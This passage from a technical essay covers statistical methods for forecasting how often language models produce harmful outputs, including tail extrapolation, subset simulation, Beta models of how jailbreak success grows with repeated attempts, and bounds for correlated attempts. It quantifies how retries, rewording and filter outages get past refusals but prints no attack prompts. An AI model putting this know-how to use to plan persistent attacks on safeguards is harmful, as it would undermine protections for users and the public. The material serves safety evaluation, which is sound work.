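Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from prompts that the test doesn't contain. They measure the success probability of each of m test prompts, look at how quickly the highest values rise, and assume that the trend continues. To make the trend roughly a straight line, they convert each success probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative. Any score on the extended line therefore converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

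Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with the sign of b reversed.)

Suppose in a test of 1,000 prompts the line passes through a success probability of 0.0001 for the top 1 in 100 and 0.001 for the top 1 in 1,000. Extending the line gives the following values.

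| Share of prompts above this level | Score ψ | Success probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 | extrapolation |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.021 | extrapolation |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 0.054 | extrapolation |

Each row multiplies −log p by 0.75. In the fitted tail, the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 prompts have an average success probability of about 0.003, so they add about 3 in a million to the mean rate. The single most dangerous prompt in the test would add only 1 in a million to an ordinary average. For 100,000 random attempts, the fitted tail alone gives λ = 0.3 and a 26% chance of at least one event.

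Jones and colleagues simulate this chance with the product formula described earlier. For each deployment prompt, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and take the success probability at that position in the distribution, ordered from lowest to highest. They use the value observed in the test if u is below 1 − 1/m, and the fitted line otherwise. With m = 1,000 test prompts, only about 100 of every 100,000 simulated prompts get their probability from the line, but those few can account for much of the risk.

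Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples, gives the straight line some theoretical support. It shows that under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that produces this straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls during training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

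Extrapolation would not work in the opening example, because all the prompts in a typical test there have a success probability of zero, which has no finite score, so there is no line to fit. Even if the other prompts had small positive probabilities, their trend might not reveal one unusual prompt that succeeds half the time. The method works if the most dangerous prompts are more extreme versions of those in the test, but the ten highest scores may show no sign of a jailbreak that works by an entirely different mechanism. Importance sampling can help with the fitting by giving positive estimates for prompts on which plain sampling finds no events.

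### How accurate the forecasts were

For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used small random subsets to forecast the results for larger sets. To save compute, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution, so its forecast for the tail depends largely on ordinary prompts.

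The study used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one event in 10,000 to 500,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 20), compared with 2.5 (a factor of about 300) for the log-normal fit. The error grew slowly with the number of queries, from 1.1 orders of magnitude at 10,000 to 1.4 at 500,000. The larger deployments reused queries from the same pool of 100,000, so they could not contain any query too rare to appear in that pool.

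Jones and colleagues also forecast the success probability of the worst query, for up to 90,000 queries. Their method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. It underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit, so it erred on the cautious side more often. They report that 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of 10.

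Much of the error comes from which prompts the test happens to include. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given success probability had an average error of 0.80 orders of magnitude when based on a single test. Averaging, on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts from many random tests of the same size reduced the error to 0.38. A line through only ten points can shift a lot when one or two of them change, so a larger test would help even if it found no events.

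Testing for a fixed sentence is a limitation because a model can give the same harmful information in many other ways. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a relevant keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues don't report aggregate risk (the chance of at least one event) for this experiment, so the evidence for forecasting it comes from the tests with fixed sentences.

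The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion deployment prompts means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, so the errors don't reflect any change in what users send. Attackers who adapt to the model would probably make the forecasts too low.

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast, using importance sampling to estimate the success probabilities. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful queries into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), then forecast the chance that the worst deployment prompt would exceed various levels. The forecasts were close to the true values. However, each query had 25 rewordings, so nearly every query must have appeared in both sets, which makes the task easier than forecasting for new queries. The deployment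 set was also little more than twice the size of the test set.

### What a twentyfold error does to the chance

When λ is small, a twentyfold error in the chance of at least one event means a twentyfold error in λ. The table shows how the chance changes if the true λ is 20 times lower or higher than the forecast.

| Forecast λ | Chance if λ is 20 times lower | Chance at the forecast | Chance if λ is 20 times higher |
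|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A forecast with this error can still be useful if λ is far from 1. If the forecast λ is 100, an event is almost certain even if the forecast is 20 times too high. If it is 0.001, the chance is at most about 2% even if the forecast is 20 times too low. Between about 0.05 and 20, the same error can change the conclusion. A factor of 20 is only the typical error, so a developer who needs a reliable limit should allow for a larger one.

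If the forecast is λ = 5 and the true value is 100, the chance of at least one event is above 99% in both cases, so the forecast of that chance looks nearly perfect. The accuracy of such forecasts therefore doesn't show how accurate an estimate of total harm would be.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Wang and colleagues' method, SCARCE, uses *subset simulation*, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. A scoring rule measures how close each sample is to a failure. The program keeps the closest 10%, generates new samples that are at least as close, and repeats this until it reaches failures. Five stages, each with a probability of one in ten, multiply to 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 samples per stage, this takes about 100,000 samples, while counting events directly would take ten million for the same precision.

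Engineers usually design the scoring rule by hand, but there is no obvious measure of how close a prompt and reply are to a jailbreak. SCARCE scores the internal representations of a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B. High scores don't perfectly identify jailbreaks, so Wang and colleagues multiply the estimated rate of high scores by the share of high scores that are real jailbreaks, then divide by the share of jailbreaks that get high scores. This is the same correction as dividing hand-checked flags by a judge's sensitivity.

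In a test on jailbreak attempts against Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so this doesn't mean the method is accurate to within 2.6%. That uncertainty is still small compared with a factor of 20. If λ is 1, a 28% uncertainty puts the chance of at least one event between 51% and 72%.

The small rates also make the test look harder than it was. The attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time, which is easy to count, and Wang and colleagues got the small rates by multiplying these by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. The correction also depends on the type of attack. When they applied the correction calculated for the original attacks to another type, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% only after they recalculated the correction with labelled examples of the new type.

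SCARCE's statistical guarantee limits only overestimates. Under its assumptions, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 20 times the target probability. A safety evaluator would worry more about an estimate that is 20 times too low.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy depends on how well the representations separate jailbreaks from normal replies, that the method does not cover open-ended deployment, and that multiplying by the share of attackers does not model how users behave. The multiplication treats everyone else's contribution as negligible, which may be wrong. If 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker and attacks succeed 5% of the time, attackers add 5 events per 100,000 attempts. GPT-5.4 produced 13.7 violence events per 100,000 turns of ordinary traffic. At that rate, an estimate for violent content that left out ordinary users would miss most of λ.

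## Many attempts with the same prompt

A person whose request is refused can send it again, perhaps with small random changes to the wording. The mean rate across prompts no longer determines the chance of at least one event, because every attempt depends on the success probability of that one request, p. If the wording changes at random, p in this section is the average over the possible changes.

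### Why retries succeed less often than the mean rate suggests

Suppose someone picks a prompt at random and tries it k times. If its success probability is p, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the choice of prompt gives

chance of at least one = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k.

The right-hand side is the chance for k different random prompts. The inequality holds because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. Its second derivative, k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), is never negative, so the curve never falls below any of its tangents. The tangent at p̄ gives, for every p,

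(1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − p̄)^k − k(1 − p̄)^(k−1) · (p − p̄).

Averaging both sides over the population removes the last term, because p − p̄ averages to zero. The average probability of k failures is therefore at least (1 − p̄)^k. The two sides are equal only if k is 1 or every prompt has the same success probability. For k = 2, the gap is exactly Var(p), the variance of the success probabilities.

In the two-group example, the two sides of this inequality are the earlier figures of 1% for 1,000 tries with one random prompt and 63% for 1,000 different prompts. Real traffic falls between them. If q is the chance that one random prompt succeeds within k tries, then the chance of at least one success across m independently chosen prompts with k tries each is 1 − (1 − q)^m. The expected number of successes is 1 in every row of the table.

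| How 1,000 attempts are divided | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 63.2% |
| 500 prompts, twice each | 61.4% |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 48.0% |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 9.6% |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 times | 1.0% |

Trying each prompt twice makes little difference here, but trying it ten times does, because by then a vulnerable prompt has probably already succeeded, and further successes don't change whether the event happens at least once.

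*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) applies the same inequality to variations of a single request. Suppose half the wordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. If each of ten tries uses a fresh random wording, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If all ten use the same randomly chosen wording, the chance is only 45%. To predict the effect of retries, an evaluator therefore has to vary the wording in the test as much as users would.

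### The expected count depends on the prompt

The Poisson rule still holds for a known list of attempts, even if the list contains the same prompt 1,000 times. Each attempt has the same success probability p, the expected count is λ = 1,000p, and the error of the Poisson approximation is at most p. In the two-group example, λ is 100 for a vulnerable prompt and 0 for any other, so the rule correctly gives a chance of practically 1 for the first and exactly 0 for the second.

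The correct calculation averages 1 − e^(−λ) over the prompts that might have been picked. Averaging λ before applying the rule is a mistake, because no prompt in the population has the average value of 1. When λ varies like this, the total is no longer a Poisson count. If λ follows a gamma distribution, for example, the total is negative binomial.

People may also stop once they get what they wanted. This doesn't change the chance of at least one event, but it reduces the expected count. If everyone in the two-group example stops at the first success or after 1,000 failures, a vulnerable prompt receives about 10 attempts on average and the others receive 1,000. The log then contains about one event per 100,000 attempts, a hundredth of the mean rate over randomly chosen prompts. Each series of attempts produces at most one event, so the expected count per series equals its chance of success,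 1%. For traffic with many retries, it is often simplest to measure how often a whole series succeeds.

### A Beta model of success probabilities

To predict the results of retrying a prompt, an evaluator needs to know how the success probability p varies across prompts. Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The chance of at least one success in k tries with the same prompt depends on the whole shape of this distribution, whereas the chance with k different random prompts depends only on its mean.

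The average probability of k failures has an exact formula. Multiplying the Beta density by (1 − p)^k gives another curve of the same form, with β + k in place of β. The area under that curve is therefore a ratio of two standard constants, which simplifies to a product of k fractions:

average of (1 − p)^k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. After nine failures, the tenth succeeds with probability 0.4/13.4, or 3.0%. The probability falls because nine failures are evidence that the query was hard to begin with.

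For ten attempts the product is 4/4.4 × 5/5.4 × … × 13/13.4 = 0.593, so the chance of at least one success is 41%. The mean rate alone would give 1 − (4/4.4)^10, or 61%.

| Attempts with one random query | Beta model | From the mean rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.99% |

The population with α = 4 and β = 40 has the same mean, but its queries have more similar success rates. Ten tries with one of its queries produce at least one success 58% of the time, much closer to the 61% for ten different queries.

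When k is much larger than β, the product is close to a power law:

average of (1 − p)^k ≈ C · k^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the example C is 1.69, and each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the probability of failure by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 6,600 attempts, whereas the mean rate suggests 32. The approximation is poor for small k. At k = 10 it gives a 67% chance of failure instead of 59%, but Feng and colleagues' correction, which replaces k with k + β + (α − 1)/2, removes nearly all of this error.

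A smaller α means that failures decline more slowly as attempts increase. The formula given by Feng and colleagues implies this, but in one passage they mistakenly say that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly and the required number of attempts modest.

The power law comes from the hardest queries. For any single query, the probability of failing all k attempts falls exponentially with k. After k attempts, most queries with a success probability well above 1/k have succeeded, and most of those well below it haven't. For large k, the share of queries that still haven't succeeded therefore depends on how many have success probabilities near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average failure probability follows a power law with exponent b if the density of the success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1)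 near zero. Under mild conditions the converse is also true. The Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, so it gives a power law with exponent α.

Under a Beta distribution, no prompt has a success probability of exactly zero, so every prompt is predicted to succeed eventually. For populations like the two-group example, Feng and colleagues add a separate group that never succeeds, so the chance of success levels off below 100% as attempts increase. A test may not be able to distinguish prompts that never succeed from prompts that almost never do. If the safe prompts in the two-group example succeeded once in ten million attempts, the chance of an event in 1,000 attempts with one random prompt would rise only from 1.00% to 1.01%. In ten million attempts, it would rise from 1% to about 64%.

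### Fitting the model to test results

Suppose an evaluator tries each query n times and query i produces x_i events. Under the Beta model, the probability of this result is

(number of ways to choose x_i attempts from n) × B(x_i + α, n − x_i + β)/B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the queries and uses a numerical optimizer to find the α and β that make the product largest. This is a *maximum likelihood* fit.

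The fit requires more than one attempt per query. With one attempt each, the probability of an event depends on α and β only through α/(α + β), so the data can't show how much the queries differ. In Feng and colleagues' simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 queries. Predicting retries therefore calls for a different test from estimating the mean rate, which is best done with a new prompt for every attempt.

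Once they have α, Feng and colleagues usually start from the observed share of queries with no event in n attempts and extend it along the power law:

predicted share with no event in N attempts = observed share × (n/N)^α.

If α is 0.4 and 26.4% of queries have no event after 100 attempts, the predicted share with no event after 1,000 attempts is 26.4% × 0.398, or 10.5%. The model's exact figure is 10.6%. Starting from an observed share also makes the prediction less sensitive to errors in β and to departures from the Beta shape.

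### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful queries from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They used three automated ways of varying the requests, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per query to establish the true success rates, then drew 100 of those attempts at random for the test.

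In one study, researchers used 100 attempts per query to predict the share of queries that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that treats each query's observed success rate as its true rate.

The largest error in the Beta predictions was 6 points, for one set of random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini. The true share was 88.6%, the Beta prediction was 82.5% and the simpler method gave 67.0%. The Beta predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate.

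The experiment also shows that a method with a higher mean rate can succeed on fewer queries when each is attempted many times. On GPT-4.1-mini, under the HarmBench judge, one way of varying requests had a fitted mean rate of 27% and another had 15%. With 15 attempts per query, the second had already succeeded on more queries. Within 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 93% of them, against 75% for the first. The first had a much smaller α, 0.16 against 0.37, so more of its queries kept failing.

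The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the twelve combinations. They attribute the poorer fits to borderline results or an excess of queries that almost never or almost always succeeded. Both models are older and less capable than current ones. The fitted α and β describe these 159 queries and these ways of varying them, so a different mix of requests would need a new fit.

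### Why plugging in the observed rates fails

The simpler method estimates query i's success probability as x_i/n, which makes the chance of at least one success in N attempts 1 − (1 − x_i/n)^N. For a query with no successes in the test, this chance is zero however large N is.

A query with a success probability of 0.002 has an 82% chance of producing no events in 100 attempts, in which case the predicted chance of at least one event in 1,000 attempts is zero. If it produces one event, the estimated success probability is 0.01 and the predicted chance is over 99.9%. The average prediction over many tests is about 18%, but the true chance is 86%.

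These errors don't cancel because of the convexity inequality. The observed rate is right on average, but it varies from test to test, and averaging 1 − (1 − p)^N over a varying p always gives a result that is too low. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the simpler method's average prediction was below the true share in eleven combinations and equal to it in the one where every query succeeded.

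In the Beta model, a query with no events in n attempts contributes to the likelihood the probability of n failures, averaged over the Beta distribution. These failures lower the estimate of the query's success probability but don't set it to zero. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, a query that has failed 100 times still has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 900 attempts.

### Three accounts of the curve's shape

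Hughes and colleagues reported the power law for jailbreaks in 2024. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Hughes's team retried harmful requests with random variations and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts was roughly a·k^(−b). When most requests succeed, this value is close to the share that fail. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't fit because its failures fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request in the set had succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard requests remained to slow the decline.

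Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a formula that covers both cases:

share with no event ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

With μ = 0 this is a power law. If μ is above zero, even the hardest request has a success probability of at least 1 − e^(−μ) on each attempt. Once k is well above ν/μ, the exponential factor dominates and almost every request has succeeded at least once. Halder and colleagues found power-law growth without added adversarial text and exponential growth with enough of it, mainly on weaker models. This change came from making each attempt more likely to succeed, so it doesn't show that a power law for one kind of attempt must turn exponential as k grows. Their calculations also could not resolve failure rates below about 0.001, where the end of the curve would be most informative.

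Biroli disputes both the fixed exponent and the crossover, arguing that the logarithm of the success probability is roughly normally distributed across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising slowly instead of settling at α.

To test this, Biroli tried 400 harmful requests on two Qwen2.5 models, with 10,000 random variations of each request. On the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the exponent rose from 0.49 at 100 attempts to 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A Beta model's exponent also rises at first, while k is comparable to β. But β was below 17 in all of Feng and colleagues' fits, so the exponents in those fits would be nearly constant beyond a few hundred attempts.

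Biroli then fitted the three models to results from up to 100 variations and used them to predict the share of requests with no event for up to 10,000 variations. The table gives the typical factor by which each prediction was wrong, converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Model and judge | Biroli's model | Beta model | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | about 20 |
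| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Biroli's model was the most accurate in all four cases. Although it has five parameters and the Beta model has two, it also better predicted requests left out of the fit. The fit used 300 outputs for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 outputs per request, so the result is evidence about the shape of the curve but doesn't show that a small test could predict it as well. Most of the variations were made by adding noise to the model's internal encoding of the request, which an ordinary user could not do. A smaller experiment with random changes to the text supported the same general form.

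### Whether the exponential crossover is real

Biroli attributes the reported crossover to the limited number of requests in a test set. The average chance of no event over a finite set is a sum of exponentials, one per request. After enough attempts, only the hardest request still has an appreciable chance of having produced no event, so the curve follows that request's exponential. The hardest request in a larger set is usually harder, so the crossover comes later. Biroli found this pattern in random subsets of the 400 requests.

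Halder and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it. A stronger attack raises the success probability of the hardest request, which would bring the crossover within the range of the experiment whether or not harder requests exist outside the set. Repeating the experiment with many more requests would help separate the two accounts. If the crossover moved to a larger k, it would probably be an effect of the set's size. If it stayed in place, that would be better evidence of a real minimum success probability.

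A judge's false positives can also produce a crossover. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000, a request that never produces harm still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 1,000 attempts. On the smaller Qwen model, the Granite judge's results turned exponential after about 100 attempts. Biroli checked a sample of outputs by hand, including 97 outputs from the 20 hardest requests that Granite alone had flagged. Only 2 of those 97 were harmful, so that crossover reflects the judge's errors more than the model's behaviour. With the stricter HarmBench judge, Biroli's fitted model puts the crossover at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment.

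### What the shape means for extrapolation

Suppose 10% of requests have produced no event after 100 attempts, and the exponent there is 0.5. The table shows three ways to extend the curve beyond that point. The second row uses the average rise in the exponent that Biroli measured on the larger Qwen model between 100 and 3,000 attempts, and assumes that this rise continues.

| Assumed shape beyond 100 attempts | No event after 1,000 | No event after 10,000 |
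|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent of 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Exponent rising by 0.27 per tenfold increase | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Exponent of 0.4 with every success probability at least 0.001 | 1.6% | practically zero |

Someone retrying one random request has at least a 99% chance of success within 10,000 attempts under all three assumptions, so the choice of assumption hardly matters to them. It matters much more to a developer who wants to know how many requests the model will still refuse. If each of 10,000 requests were tried 10,000 times, about 100 would produce no event under the first assumption, 30 under the second and none under the third. If Biroli is right, a fixed power law understates a persistent user's success, which could partly explain why Feng and colleagues' predictions tend to be too low.

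The dispute concerns the requests with the lowest success probabilities. The chance of at least one event across varied traffic usually depends more on the requests with the highest probabilities, because they succeed early and account for most of the expected count. An evaluator mainly concerned with many users sending different requests therefore does not need to settle the shape of the curve.

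Convexity also limits the answer without any assumption about the shape. Let F(n) be the average probability of no event in n attempts with one random request. For N attempts, where N is larger than n,

F(n)^(N/n) ≤ F(N) ≤ F(n).

The upper limit holds because more attempts can't make failure more likely. The lower limit comes from applying the convexity inequality to blocks of n attempts. In the two-group example, F(100) is 0.99, so the chance of an event within 1,000 attempts is between 1% and 9.6%. Given only the mean rate, it could be anything up to 63%.

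These limits hold for any mix of requests if F(n) is accurate and each retry of a request has the same, independent chance of success. They don't cover a person who learns from each refusal, because later attempts may then be more likely to succeed.

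## Events that share a cause

The Poisson rule assumes that attempts are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail in live traffic. For example, someone may post wording that works online, and thousands of people may copy it. One user may send fifty slightly different versions of the same request. A filter that blocks harmful outputs may break for an hour, or a model update may shift the success probability of every prompt at once. Attackers may also change their approach after reading the refusals they get.

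A shared cause can reduce the chance of at least one event from 63% to 21% without changing the mean rate, and a test that draws random prompts on a single afternoon may not detect it. Differences in rate between prompts usually cause much smaller errors in the rule's estimate.

The right correction depends on which attempts the shared cause affects. One user's near-copies of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together but don't affect anyone else's attempts, so an evaluator can group them. A broken filter affects every attempt made while it is broken, so the evaluator has to treat λ itself as random.

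### A bound for local dependence

Chen adapted Stein's method to counts of dependent events in 1975. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1989), in *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations*, present his result in a form that often needs only the probabilities of single events and of pairs. For each attempt i, the evaluator chooses a neighbourhood, which contains i itself and the attempts most closely related to it. Write p_ij for the probability that attempts i and j are both events. The bound uses three sums:

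- b1 adds up p_i·p_j for every attempt i and every j in its neighbourhood, including i itself. It measures the size of the neighbourhoods.
- b2 adds up p_ij for every attempt i and every other attempt j in its neighbourhood. It measures how often neighbours succeed together.
- b3 adds up, over all attempts, the average amount by which p_i would change if we knew every outcome outside the neighbourhood of i. It is zero if the neighbourhoods capture all the dependence.

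The error in the chance of at least one event is then at most

(b1 + b2 + b3) · (1 − e^(−λ))/λ.

When b3 is zero, this also bounds the total variation distance between the count and a Poisson count. Arratia and colleagues don't halve that distance, so their version of the second bound is twice as large. If all the attempts are independent, each neighbourhood contains a single attempt, b1 is Σp_i², and the result is Barbour and Hall's upper bound.

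The proof again compares the averages of λ·f(W + 1) and W·f(W), which are equal for a Poisson count. Attempt i contributes p_i·f(W + 1) to the first average, and f(W) to the second if it is an event. Let V be the number of events outside attempt i's neighbourhood. Replacing f(W + 1) with f(V + 1) ignores the events inside the neighbourhood, which changes the first average, summed over all attempts, by at most b1 times the largest one-step change in f. When attempt i is an event, replacing f(W) with f(V + 1) ignores the other events in its neighbourhood, which changes the second average by at most b2 times the same one-step change. The remaining difference averages to zero if each attempt is independent of everything outside its neighbourhood, and b3 accounts for any dependence that remains.

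When b3 is zero, the variance of the count is λ + b2 − b1. Joint successes therefore raise the variance above that of a Poisson count. The bound is small only if this excess is small.

The Poisson approximation can be accurate even when dependence is widespread. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, apply the bound to shared birthdays. Among 23 people there are 253 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/365. This gives λ = 0.693 and a Poisson estimate of 50.0% for the chance of at least one match. Pairs with a person in common are neighbours, which makes b1 about 0.082 and b2 about 0.080, so the error is at most 11.6 percentage points. The exact chance is 50.7%, so the actual error is 0.7 points.

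The rule's estimate is slightly too low here, but it can also be too high. Arratia and colleagues consider five people and a seven-day week in which two thirds of births fall on one day. The rule gives a 99.0% chance of a match, and the exact chance is 98.8%.

### Users who send near-copies

Suppose 100 users each pick a request at random from the two-group example and send ten near-copies of it, all with the same success probability. This matches the earlier case of 1,000 attempts split across 100 prompts, where the rule gives 63.2% and the true chance is 48.0%.

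One user's ten attempts form a neighbourhood, so b1 is 1,000 × 10 × 0.001² = 0.01. The request is vulnerable with probability 0.01, and two attempts by the same user then both succeed with probability 0.1², so p_ij is 0.0001, a hundred times what it would be for independent attempts. Each attempt has nine neighbours, so b2 is 1,000 × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.9. The users are independent, so b3 is zero.

The bound is 0.91 × 0.632 = 0.575, so the rule could be wrong by up to 57.5 percentage points, although the actual error is 15 points. The bound is large enough to show that the Poisson count may be a bad fit, but it is too loose to use as a correction.

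Sending near-copies isn't a problem in itself. With the same users and the same number of attempts, if every request succeeded on 1 attempt in 1,000, p_ij would be one in a million, b2 would be 0.009, and the bound would be only 1.2 points.

The remedy is to count users with at least one event instead of counting events. A user's request is vulnerable with probability 0.01, and ten attempts with a vulnerable request succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.651. Each user therefore has a probability of 0.00651 of getting at least one harmful output, and the expected number of such users is 0.651. The rule now gives 1 − e^(−0.651), or 47.9%. By Barbour and Hall's bound, this is within about 0.3 percentage points of the exact figure.

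To use this remedy, an evaluator has to measure the share of users with at least one event, not the share of attempts that produce one. The expected number of harmful outputs is still 1, so each affected user gets about 1.5 on average. Estimating total harm also requires this average.

The same idea works for other events that come in clumps, such as ten heads in a row starting somewhere in the first 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of starting points is 1,000/1,024, or 0.98. The rule then gives a chance of 62%, which is too high because a run of twelve heads counts as three starting points. Arratia and colleagues count only the first starting point in each run, which halves the expected count to 0.49 and gives a chance of 39%. Two such starting points can't occur close together, so b2 is zero, and their theorem puts the error below 0.6 percentage points.

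Counting by user doesn't always separate independent events, because one person may have several accounts, and people who have never met may use the same jailbreak from a forum. An evaluator could instead count the techniques that produced at least one event, if they can tell which outputs came from the same technique. This stops working when one technique accounts for most of the harmful traffic, because there are no longer many separate groups to count.

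### A cause that affects every prompt

Suppose a filter stops most harmful outputs but is down for one hour in every 100, at random. The expected number of harmful outputs that get past it is 0.5 in a normal hour and 50.5 in an hour when it is down. The average is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50.5, or 1 per hour, so the rule gives a 63.2% chance of at least one in a randomly chosen hour. The true chance is 0.99 × 39.3% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 40%.

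If we knew whether the filter was working, the attempts within an hour could be independent. If we don't know, seeing an event makes an outage more likely, which raises the probability of an event on every other attempt in that hour. No choice of neighbourhood gives a useful Chen–Stein bound. If each neighbourhood contains only one attempt, b3 is about 0.99. If each contains every attempt, b1 is 1 and b2 is about 26. In both cases the bound on the error exceeds 60 percentage points.

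A test can easily miss the cause. If the evaluator sends all the test prompts in one hour, there is a 99% chance that the filter is working, in which case the test measures half the long-run mean rate. Sending more prompts in that hour only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Spreading the test over many hours helps, but there is still a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen hours include no outage.

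In general, let λ vary from one period to the next, with mean m. Given λ, the count is Poisson, so

chance of at least one = 1 − average of e^(−λ) ≤ 1 − e^(−m),

by the same convexity argument as for repeated prompts. The variance of the count is m plus the variance of λ. A cause that moves all prompts together therefore never raises the chance of at least one event for a given mean rate, but it does make the number of events more variable.

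### The negative binomial count

To calculate the chance, we need a distribution for λ. A common choice is the gamma distribution, which has a mean m and a shape k. When k is small, λ is usually close to zero and occasionally very large. Its density is proportional to λ^(k−1)·e^(−kλ/m), and averaging e^(−λ) over it by the same method as in the Beta model gives

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 + m/k)^(−k).

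The count then has a *negative binomial distribution* with variance m + m²/k, where m is the mean and k is the shape. For a mean of 1 and a shape of 0.1, the variance is 11 and the chance of at least one event is 1 − 11^(−0.1), or about 21%.

| Distribution of λ, with mean 1 | Variance of the count | At least one event | Ten or more events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (Poisson count) | 1 | 63.2% | 1 in 9 million |
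| Gamma, shape 10 | 1.1 | 61.4% | 1 in 610,000 |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 2 | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Gamma, shape 0.1 | 11 | 21.3% | 2.8% |
| Gamma, shape 0.01 | 101 | 4.5% | 1.9% |

With a shape of 0.1, events happen in about a third as many periods as under the Poisson count, but they come in larger groups. A period with at least one event has 4.7 on average, compared with 1.6 under the Poisson count. Ten or more events occur in about 1 period in 36, which is 250,000 times as often as the Poisson count predicts. An incident team sized by the Poisson count would be far too small for such a period. With a shape of 0.01, even groups of ten become less common, because nearly all the events fall in a few very large groups.

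The variance doesn't determine the chance of at least one event. In the filter example the variance is about 26, more than twice the variance for a shape of 0.1, but the chance is higher, at 40% instead of 21%. This is because a normal hour in the filter example has an expected count of 0.5, whereas with a shape of 0.1 about half of all periods have an expected count below 0.01. The 21% applies only if a gamma distribution describes the shared cause reasonably well, and it doesn't for a filter that is either working or broken.

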